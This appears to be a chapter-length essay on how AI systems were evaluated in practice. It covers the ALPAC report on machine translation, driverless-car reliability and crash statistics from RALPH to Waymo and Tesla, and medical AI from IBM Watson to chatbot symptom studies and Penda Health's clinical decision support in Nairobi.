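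To judge translation quality, the committee relied on an experiment by one of its members, the Harvard psychologist John Carroll. He took six English versions of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by machines, and drew 144 sentences at random. His raters were eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen English speakers who read it well. No rater saw more than one version of a sentence or knew who or what had translated it.

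The raters first scored how intelligible each translated sentence was, from 1 for hopeless to 9 for perfectly clear. To measure fidelity, Carroll then showed them the original, or a careful English version if they had no Russian, and had them score how much it added to what they had understood from the translation. If it added a great deal, the translation had lost or distorted the meaning.

The students gave the three human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the three machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Carroll described a 5 as a sentence whose general idea becomes clear only after considerable study. The fidelity scores ranked the six versions in almost the same order. A few machine-translated sentences scored higher than a few human-translated ones, so someone choosing examples for a demonstration could still have found good ones.

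The committee printed samples to show what these scores meant. One system translated a Russian word that means both "onion" and "bow" as "onion/bow" and left the choice to the reader. Another translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".

Editors could correct such output, but that took time. The committee had 23 translators translate one passage and correct a machine translation of another, and they averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. The four fastest translators lost about a third of their speed when correcting, while the four slowest gained about as much. The Air Force's translation centre corrected all its machine output, and its documents took 109 days on average. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used freelance translators, guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

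To compare costs, ALPAC imagined an agency whose analysts read 11 million words of Russian a year.

| Method | Estimated yearly cost | Quality, in the committee's view |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | $440,000 | Good |
| Machine translation with human correction | $400,000 | Fair |
| Outside contractors | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Translators using computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
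| Joint Publications Research Service | $240,000 | Fair |
| Uncorrected machine translation | At least $80,000 | Unsatisfactory |

Uncorrected output looks like a bargain until one counts the readers' time. For every 1,000 Russian words, the Research Service charged $21.60 and the machine cost $7.63, a saving of $13.97. Carroll's raters took about twice as long over machine sentences, which the committee took to mean an extra 0.08 hours per 1,000 words. At $10 an hour, each reader used up 80 cents of the saving:

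saving = 13.97 − 0.80 × (number of readers)

The saving ran out between the seventeenth and eighteenth reader. One agency sent most of its translations to 175 people.

This is a good way to test a tool because it counts the trouble the tool causes its users. The result depends heavily on the reading time, however. The committee also cited a study in which physics readers were only 21% slower with uncorrected output, which would move the break-even point to between 65 and 85 readers. But the physics readers also understood much less, and the committee did not check how many of the 175 people read their copies. Uncorrected output was therefore a poor choice for a widely read document, but probably a sensible one for a paper that two or three specialists wanted to look at.

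ALPAC also thought there was little unmet need for translation. The Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 a month. Around 500 more were looking for work through the Washington employment office, and a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. The committee said there was no point in meeting "some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation". It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system, and recommended funding research in linguistics and aids to human translators.

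### The money and the critics

The committee estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer, because the total included conferences, computer equipment and the committee's own costs. Most of this funding soon ended. The National Science Foundation's information office stopped supporting machine translation directly, and Nelson (1967), reporting for Science, wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose". The Air Force continued its support, and the University of Texas kept a project going until 1975. But several universities had stopped work before the report came out, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. According to Hutchins, substantial American funding returned about twenty years after the report.

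Officials who ran the research programmes objected at once. Titus (1967), in *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation*, reported their complaint that the committee had judged the Air Force on translations from 1964 or earlier. They also denied a surplus of translators. The Air Force had advertised two posts nationwide and failed to fill them, and the Washington list included foreign visitors and people nobody had tested on technical texts.

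Their best evidence came from Oak Ridge, the atomic research laboratory in Tennessee. Scientists there read uncorrected machine translations and liked them because they came much faster than human ones. ALPAC had written that it knew of only two attempts to give readers uncorrected output and that both had failed. Oak Ridge is a counterexample, but a small one, since its computer translated about 200,000 words a year, as many as the Air Force's machine translated in two days.

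Hutchins also objects that the committee compared working systems with the 1954 demonstration and remarked that the old sentences were more readable than the new ones. They were more readable because Garvin had built the demonstration program around them, whereas the later systems had to translate whatever text they were given. The committee knew that the early samples were "deceptively encouraging", but it still used them to make the later results look like a decline.

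Hutchins also criticises ALPAC for considering only one customer, the American government, and one task, translating Russian into English. It ignored companies that sold goods abroad and countries with several official languages. The committee had answered the question its sponsors asked, but readers took the answer as a verdict on machine translation in general. Hutchins agrees that the committee was right to be sceptical about quality.

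### After the report

One of the samples ALPAC printed probably came from a predecessor of SYSTRAN, a system built by Peter Toma, another Georgetown researcher who had left to start a company. The Air Force installed SYSTRAN for Russian in 1970, and the European Commission bought an English-to-French version in 1976. Commission staff often used it to get the gist of a document. From 1977 a Canadian system called Météo translated weather forecasts into French, which took only a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns. Garvin's approach had needed the same conditions, but Météo had users who wanted the translations.

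In the late 1980s, IBM researchers tried having a computer learn to translate from examples. They gave it the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French, and it estimated from millions of words which phrases corresponded. Google launched its free Translate service using this statistical approach in 2006. In 2016 it switched to neural networks, which process a whole sentence together, and reported about 60% fewer errors on several major language pairs.

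In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched human translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to judge whole articles instead of separate sentences, and the translators preferred the human versions. Carroll had also scored sentences one at a time, which was enough to tell good translations from bad ones in 1964 but could not reveal that a system had translated a name in two different ways on the same page.

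Language models have since overtaken specialised systems. In the field's main annual competition in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, came first in nine of eleven language pairs. The organisers still put "MT Is Not Solved Yet" in the title of their report. Models have improved a great deal since then, but languages with little written text remain harder to translate, and a person still needs to check a translated contract or medical leaflet. Google said in 2025 that people were translating about a trillion words a month with its services.

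Hardly any of those words would ever have gone to a human translator, because they come from menus, messages and web pages whose readers want the meaning within seconds and for free. ALPAC could not have found this demand by counting unemployed translators, though the scientists at Oak Ridge already had it on a small scale. They knew enough physics to guess what a garbled sentence meant, so they could use bad translations half a century before good ones arrived. People did want machine translation, as Dostert believed, but he was wrong to think that more rules like Garvin's would provide it.

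## Driverless cars, 1995 to 2026

Driverless cars were of little use until they were very nearly perfect, because a passenger cannot make up for a car's misreading of the road the way a reader can make up for a bad translation. Engineers took 25 years to get from an impressive demonstration to a taxi service with nobody at the wheel. The cars are not generative AI, but people who build AI agents often use the cars' history to guess how long agents will take.

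### The drive across America

On 23 July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University set out from Pittsburgh for San Diego in a Pontiac minivan. It was steered by RALPH, a program they had developed only a few months earlier. RALPH used video of the lane markings, road edges, ruts and the car in front to find the middle of the lane. Pomerleau and Jochem wanted to gather data on many kinds of road and to show that the idea was practical. RALPH steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or about 98%, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015).

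The 98% covers only steering. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!* notes that the researchers worked the throttle and brake. They also steered for the other 50 miles, when RALPH encountered low sun, shadows or fresh tarmac without lane markings. Nobody knew in advance where they would need to steer, so someone had to watch the road for all 2,850 miles.

Pomerleau and Jochem then started a company to sell a version of RALPH that warned commercial drivers when they drifted out of their lane. The program monitored the person's driving, so its mistakes usually caused nothing worse than a needless warning.

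In 2015, a car from the parts supplier Delphi drove itself for 99% of a trip between San Francisco and New York. That was one percentage point more than in 1995, although the newer car controlled far more than the steering. Pomerleau recalled that in 1995 his team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, and he now thought it was another five or ten away. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020.

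### Races, private rides and missed launch dates

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, set a stricter test. It offered prizes for vehicles that could finish a course with nobody aboard, and gave the teams the desert route only two hours before the start. In 2004 the best vehicle covered about seven of 142 miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's won. In 2007 the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars on a closed air base. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's won.

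Google hired several of the racing engineers in 2009. Its founders picked ten difficult routes in California, each 100 miles long, and asked the team to complete every one without a person taking over. The team did so by the autumn of 2010. It could restart a route after a failure, so it had shown only that the car could complete each route at least once.

Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, rode in one of Google's cars in about 2014. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the car had driven him around Palo Alto perfectly and that he had thought the product was very close. Many people in the industry thought so too.

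| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | Waymo's public service began in 2020, in part of one metropolitan area |
| Ford, 2016: a car without a steering wheel or pedals will carry paying passengers by 2021 | Ford stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing its system, in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
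| Waymo, 2018: within a few years it will have enough new cars for a million rides a day | It gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026 |
| Musk, 2019: Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | It had about 1,300 in December 2026 |

The forecasters had seen systems that drove well most of the time and underestimated the remaining work. A lack of demand does not explain these delays, since passengers filled the cars once the cars became available.

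### The march of nines

Karpathy's explanation is the march of nines, in which each further nine of reliability takes about as much work as the last. If W is the work that one nine takes, then the work needed to bring the failure rate down to f is:

work = W × log₁₀(1/f)

Suppose each nine of reliability takes a year and the job needs six nines, or 99.9999%. After the first year, the system has reached 90% reliability and the demonstration looks 90% finished, but the team has five more years to go.

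His evidence is his own estimate that his team got through two or three nines in five years at Tesla. He did not define a failure or give measurements, so the march of nines is an experienced engineer's rule of thumb, drawn mostly from one project at one company.

Tests of other machines have shown a less encouraging pattern. In 1964 James Duane of General Electric compared test records for several kinds of equipment under development. Failure rates fell steadily as testing went on, but typically so slowly that a tenfold improvement took at least a hundred times as much testing. Rarer faults take longer to find. A team must drive about a million miles, on average, to see a fault that occurs once in a million miles. Karpathy could still be right about the engineers' labour if the fleet and the simulators grow fast enough to supply the extra testing.

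### Miles per disengagement

For years the only public record of progress came from California, which makes companies testing driverless cars report each "disengagement", when the safety driver takes over or the software hands back control. Google averaged about 1,250 miles between disengagements in 2015 and 5,000 in 2016, and Waymo averaged 30,000 in 2020, a gain of about 1.4 nines in five years, nearly half of it in the first. In 2021 the average dropped below 8,000, after Waymo had moved much of its testing to the crowded streets of San Francisco.

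The drop shows how much the measure depends on where a company tests, so a firm can improve its score by choosing quiet roads. Companies also have some discretion over which takeovers to report, and a cautious safety driver who takes over early makes the software look worse. The measure does not apply to cars with no safety driver.

Driverless cars still get help from remote staff. Karpathy suspected that the companies had moved the driver somewhere passengers couldn't see, though he admitted that he knew nothing about Waymo's arrangements. California now publishes some of the numbers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about four for every 100 rides and one every 200 miles. Waymo says that its remote staff advise the car and do not steer it. If so, one person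 can look after many cars, but the service still depends on people to handle situations that the software cannot.

### RAND's 275 million miles

Passengers care more about crashes than disengagements, but serious crashes are so rare that a company needs an enormous number of miles to measure how often they happen. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND.

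American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a company that wants to be 95% confident that its cars are no worse must drive this far without a death:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock then asked two harder questions and made the same calculations for injuries.

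| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| That its rate is no worse than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| That its rate is 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The last row shows how many miles a company would have to drive to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it were real. A larger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect, which is why Waymo's researchers could publish a clear result on injuries after only 7.1 million miles.

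Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not prove the cars safe before release. They recommended simulation, pilot schemes and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. That is roughly what happened. Waymo used simulation, track tests and driving with safety staff to decide that its cars were ready, and has since measured the results on public roads.

### Waymo's crash record

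Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It counts every crash that meets the definition, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
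| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash counts come from federally required reports. The human rates come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, with more weight given to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo's researchers also raise the human injury rate to allow for the roughly one in three injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. They don't adjust the other two rows this way, which probably favours the human drivers slightly. Waymo publishes the underlying data, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers.

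The first row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be nearly three times the observed rate, which would still be a reduction of about 85%.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the human injury rate used for comparison. Waymo's rate is only modestly lower in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 injuries per million miles. But the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so Waymo's reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. If the San Francisco benchmark is too high, for instance because police there record minor injuries more thoroughly, the estimate of the overall reduction is also too high.

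Waymo also compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for a city that wants fewer injuries, but the advantage over a sober and careful driver would be smaller. The benchmark leaves out freeways, which have fewer injuries per mile, so any freeway driving in Waymo's total would overstate its advantage. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars had driven only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped. None of these objections seems large enough to explain a reduction of 82%. The cars do best at intersections, where human drivers do worst, with 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404.

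The evidence on deaths is still inconclusive. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported that Waymo passed 300 million autonomous miles in October, which is more than RAND's requirement of 275 million. But RAND's figure assumed no deaths, and at least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars by the end of 2025. In both crashes another driver hit the Waymo from behind. RAND's method ignores fault, so two deaths raise the requirement to about 580 million miles.

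### What riders get, and what it costs

Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Californians took 1.53 million driverless rides that month, which Hubbard found was 50% more than a year earlier. But the service is not yet steady. Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months before the end of July, and ridership fell over the summer.

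Waymo also loses money. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. The division has other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unclear. Nearly 48% of the miles that Waymo's cars drove in California that quarter were without a passenger, up from 41% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may be positioning cars for new areas. Waymo has a much better answer on dependability than on Covello's question about money.

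### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported in 2023 that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers in San Francisco. On 2 October that year, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over. The car then misclassified the collision, tried to pull over as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

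California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. An average over some five million miles could not have revealed a fault that appears only when a person is under the car.

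Crash rates can also miss more common faults. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses about twenty times. Nobody was hurt, so none of these incidents appears in Waymo's table. Waymo issued a software recall that December.

Tesla began its service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying an employee who could intervene. The Austin cars did not appear to be running without these monitors until August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla announced a million unsupervised miles that September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In December it announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether these included miles with a monitor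 aboard.

The distinction matters because a monitor prevents some of the crashes that the figure is meant to measure. Tesla would need to drive about 14 million unsupervised miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its cars were no worse than the human rate in Waymo's table. Karpathy expects Tesla to overtake Waymo eventually because Tesla's cars carry fewer sensors and should be easier to produce in large numbers.

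### Does software need as many nines?

Karpathy thinks agents that write production software face the same march, because one mistake could leak the personal details of millions of people. He exempts casual programming, where little depends on the result. Patel added that agents work much faster than people. Even at human speed, a thousand agents that each made one disastrous mistake every seven years would together cause a disaster about every two and a half days.

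Patel also objected that driverless car teams spent much of their time teaching computers to recognise objects and cope with the unfamiliar, and that language models already have a good deal of that ability. Putting them into a new occupation might therefore be more like taking a finished driverless car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models generalise so well, but he accepted another of Patel's points, that copying software is vastly easier than building cars.

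Waymo's expansion partly supports Patel's view. It served five cities at the end of 2025 and added nine in the next eight months, and its injury rate in Atlanta, one of its newer cities, is close to the rate in Los Angeles. Waymo evidently had to do much of the work only once. But the job was the same in each new city, whereas an agent that moves from programming to accounting has to learn a different one.

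The bigger difference is that people can usually check software before they use it. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour, and checking an agent's attempt takes ten minutes. If the attempt is bad, the programmer discards it and does the task by hand. The agent saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in six. A passenger in a driverless car can't check and reject a turn before the car makes it.

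This helps to explain why Karpathy's view of coding agents changed so quickly. In the interview he called them impressive but expected that making them dependable would take a decade. In January 2026 he wrote that agents had produced about 20% of his code in November and about 80% in December. A month later he said that they basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since. He still warned that they made conceptual mistakes and needed watching. An agent whose error rate falls gradually can suddenly become worth using, once correcting its work takes less time than doing the work by hand.

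## Medical advice: IBM Watson, exam-passing chatbots and clinic trials

Medical advice is much harder to check than computer code. Some medical AI systems therefore give advice to clinicians, who decide how to use it. Others give it directly to patients, who may have nobody to check it.

### From the quiz show to the cancer ward

In February 2011, IBM's Watson computer beat two of the greatest champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy!, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one in many ways, and buzzed in only when the best answer's combined score was high enough. IBM had tested it on thousands of old clues and in dozens of practice games, so its win reflected real skill at the quiz.

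In October 2013, IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston held a news conference to present the Oncology Expert Advisor. This version of Watson was meant to read patients' records and medical papers and help doctors choose treatments, starting with leukaemia. The Texas Tribune (2013) wrote that Watson, already a quiz champion, had "a new problem to solve".

The project had stopped within three years. The University of Texas, which runs the hospital, published an audit in February 2017 that put the cost at $62.1 million. About $39 million went to IBM and $23 million to the consultants PwC, according to *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*. As of September 2016, no doctor was using the system to treat patients and no other hospital had tried it.

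The auditors mostly criticised how the hospital had spent the money. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reported that the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules. The auditors did not judge the quality of Watson's advice, so the audit does not show that the advice was bad. An IBM spokesperson called the pilot a success, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, but the system was never used with patients. One obstacle was that MD Anderson had moved to a new electronic record system, while the Expert Advisor worked with the old one.

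The university still wanted such a tool. Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reported that the university had invited bids from new partners and had not ruled out IBM.

### How often Watson agreed with doctors

IBM also sold a separate product, Watson for Oncology, to hospitals in several countries. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it. It sorted a patient's possible treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended" (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019, *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*). Hospitals tested it mainly by comparing its choices with those of their own specialist panels.

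| Country | Breast cancer | Lung cancer | Bowel cancer | Stomach cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96% | 81% (colon), 93% (rectal) | Not reported |
| Thailand | 76% | 91% | 89% | 78% |
| China | 79% | 97% | 91% | Not reported |

Most of these rates come from a summary of earlier studies in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*. The Chinese figure for bowel cancer comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, which covered 250 patients at a Shanghai hospital. In Thailand, the disagreements often arose because doctors followed regional guidelines. In the Chinese study of breast and lung cancer, the main reason was that patients couldn't afford some of the drugs.

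Watson's high rates of agreement with doctors are weak evidence that the product was useful. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match whenever the doctors' choice was in either of Watson's top two categories. A program can score well on that measure by listing many options. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether Watson or the doctors were right when they disagreed.

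A hospital also gains little when Watson agrees with its specialists, because the patient would have had the same treatment anyway. To show that the product was worth buying, IBM needed evidence that doctors chose better treatments after seeing Watson's advice, or that their patients lived longer. A hospital without cancer specialists might have gained a great deal from advice that matched a specialist's nine times in ten. But researchers needed specialists for the comparison, so they tested Watson at hospitals that already had them and needed its advice least.

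In July 2018 the health news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. In one example, Watson suggested a drug for a lung cancer patient with severe bleeding, although the drug's label warned that it could cause fatal bleeding. The patient was hypothetical, and nobody reported that the advice had harmed a real one. According to the documents, the problem was the training, which used a small number of cases invented by doctors instead of real patients' records.

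In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Newspapers reported a price of more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies.

### Why the quiz was easier

A Jeopardy! clue contains all the information a contestant needs and has one right answer, usually written down somewhere. IBM could train Watson on thousands of old clues with known answers. A cancer patient's details, by contrast, are scattered through several doctors' notes. MD Anderson researchers found that Watson correctly extracted clear facts, such as the diagnosis, at least 90% of the time, but facts that depended on timing, such as when a patient had received each treatment, only about 64% of the time.

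Several treatments may be reasonable for the same patient, and the doctor may not learn for years whether the choice was good. IBM therefore had no large collection of cases with known best treatments, so it trained Watson for Oncology on the preferences of one New York hospital.

Watson could also decline to answer a hard clue, while an oncologist has to choose something for every patient. A mistake made Watson lose only money in a game. At the end of the first game, it answered "Toronto" in a category about American cities, but its confidence was so low that it had bet only $947.

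### What chatbots know and what people learn from them

Language models can pass much harder tests than a quiz. In early 2023, researchers reported that ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark on the exams that American doctors must take, and soon afterwards GPT-4 beat the mark by more than 20 points. In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

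Andrew Bean and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, ran a randomized study of this use in 2024 with 1,298 British adults. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man getting a terrible headache on a night out with friends. For each, they agreed on which conditions might explain the symptoms and how urgently the person needed care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

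The volunteers imagined having the symptoms, then named possible conditions and chose what to do. Three groups used a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
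|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Volunteers with a chatbot | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| Volunteers without one | 47.0% | No significant difference from the chatbot groups |

The volunteers would have done better at naming conditions with a search engine than with a chatbot, even though the chatbot could name them almost every time. To find out why, the researchers read a sample of 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them the volunteer's first message left out important details. Even so, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations. They also mentioned irrelevant ones, and the volunteers often picked one of those or left the right one out of their answer.

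Volunteers' incomplete or confusing descriptions therefore accounted for about 25 percentage points of the drop, and another 35 or so were lost between the chatbot's reply and the volunteer's answer. *SymptomAI*, a Google study (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), attributes the drop largely to what people left out, but the conversations suggest that people had at least as much trouble using the chatbot's replies.

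The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two volunteers described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the volunteer, and the chatbots did considerably better with these simulated volunteers than with real people. That is a reason for caution about tests such as τ-bench, which rely on a simulated customer.

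The study probably makes the chatbots look somewhat worse than they would in real use. A person with a real headache can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has more reason to read the reply carefully. All three models date from 2024. But the models could already give the right answer 95% of the time, so lack of knowledge did not cause most of the trouble with naming conditions. A newer model would help mainly if it asked better questions and answered more clearly.

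### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

Breda and colleagues tested ways for a chatbot to ask better questions of people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 American users of the Fitbit app described their symptoms to one of five versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, chosen at random. One version behaved like an ordinary chatbot and let the user lead. Two worked through the topics that medical students learn to ask about, such as when the problem began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

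Each version listed possible conditions, and a list counted as correct if one of its first five entries matched the diagnosis that the user reported getting from a clinician. Accuracy averaged about 28% higher for the versions that interviewed the user than for the one that let the user lead. Lists were correct 77.5% of the time with the standard medical questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

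Gemini's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, but the doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. Only 1,228 users, about 9%, reported a diagnosis, and some may have misremembered it. The researchers scored the list on the screen and did not ask what users concluded from it. They showed that a chatbot can get a fuller story by asking for it, but not that people then make better use of the answer.

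A chatbot can also get some of the missing details from medical records. Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, randomly assigned 45 South Korean dialysis patients to a chatbot that used their own clinical data, a similar one that did not, or ordinary care. After four weeks, patients with the personalised chatbot reported fewer unanswered questions about medicines and diet than those with the general one. With only 14 patients left in each group, the researchers could not tell whether the personalised chatbot was better than ordinary care. The general chatbot appears to have been no better than ordinary care.

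Google has also tried a medical chatbot called AMIE at a clinic, where it took the medical histories of 98 patients while physicians followed every chat. The physicians never had to stop a chat on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). By the rule of three, the share of chats that would need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. Google announced the results in October under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, but the study had no comparison group, so it could not show an improvement over an ordinary visit.

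### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and treat conditions ranging from infant fevers to high blood pressure. Penda's AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the officers' work, but the officers still make every decision. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, the software reviews the notes so far and shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer may open, or a red warning that the officer must read before continuing.

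In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran without showing its warnings, so the researchers could see what the officers would have been told. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

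| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Approximate share of visits with an error, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 28% and 19% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% and 49% |

The shares in the last column are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. Raters still found a significant error in the treatment plan in about half of the visits with the tool. But the researchers estimated that the tool would prevent about 29,000 treatment errors and 22,000 diagnostic errors across the roughly 400,000 visits Penda handles each year.

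### The work behind the rollout

Penda had already tried a version that officers had to open themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Making it automatic created new problems. When Penda ran the check only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the officer had often already explained the treatment and found it awkward to change course. Early versions also gave too many red warnings about missing history. With no green tick, officers waited in case a warning was coming. The tool became slow when many people used it at once, so Penda had to rewrite it to answer in under three seconds.

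Even then, many officers ignored the warnings. In the first month, officers who could see the warnings and officers who could not both left serious ones unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then appointed respected colleagues in each clinic to explain the tool, coached officers individually, and told each officer how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

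The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% after that. Penda had changed the coaching and the software but kept the same model. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap, so the size of the improvement is unclear, but a company that only installed the tool and measured it for a month could easily have decided that it did not work.

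### Better notes or better care?

OpenAI paid for the Nairobi study, recruited the physicians who rated the notes, and helped to analyse the results. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and others worked at Penda. The raters did not know which visits had involved the tool, which limits how far anyone could have biased the result. But two raters often disagreed about the same visit, and they could judge only what the officer had written.

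AI Consult prompted officers to write more. By the end of the study, their notes averaged about 600 characters, against 490 for officers without the tool. Fuller notes would probably have raised an officer's score even if the care was identical. Some of the improvement was probably real, because officers with the tool also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. When Penda telephoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% of those in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

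Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers each saw a patient, wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and then revised the plan. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later compared both plans without being told which was which. The workers' plans did not affect treatment.

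The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the comments, and after 95% of visits they said the model helped them give better care. But the physicians who had met the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and in about 63% of the revised ones. The model led workers to order fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

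Abaluck and colleagues also gave the plans for 59 patients to academic physicians who had not met them. These reviewers found errors in the revised plans 16 percentage points less often. The clinic's physicians, judging the same patients, found a drop of 4 points, which could have been chance. The two groups differed most over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The reviewers may have known more about the long-term risks, or the clinic's physicians may have known which patients would keep taking their tablets. If the clinic's physicians were right, reviews of written notes, like those in Nairobi, can make a tool look more useful than it is.

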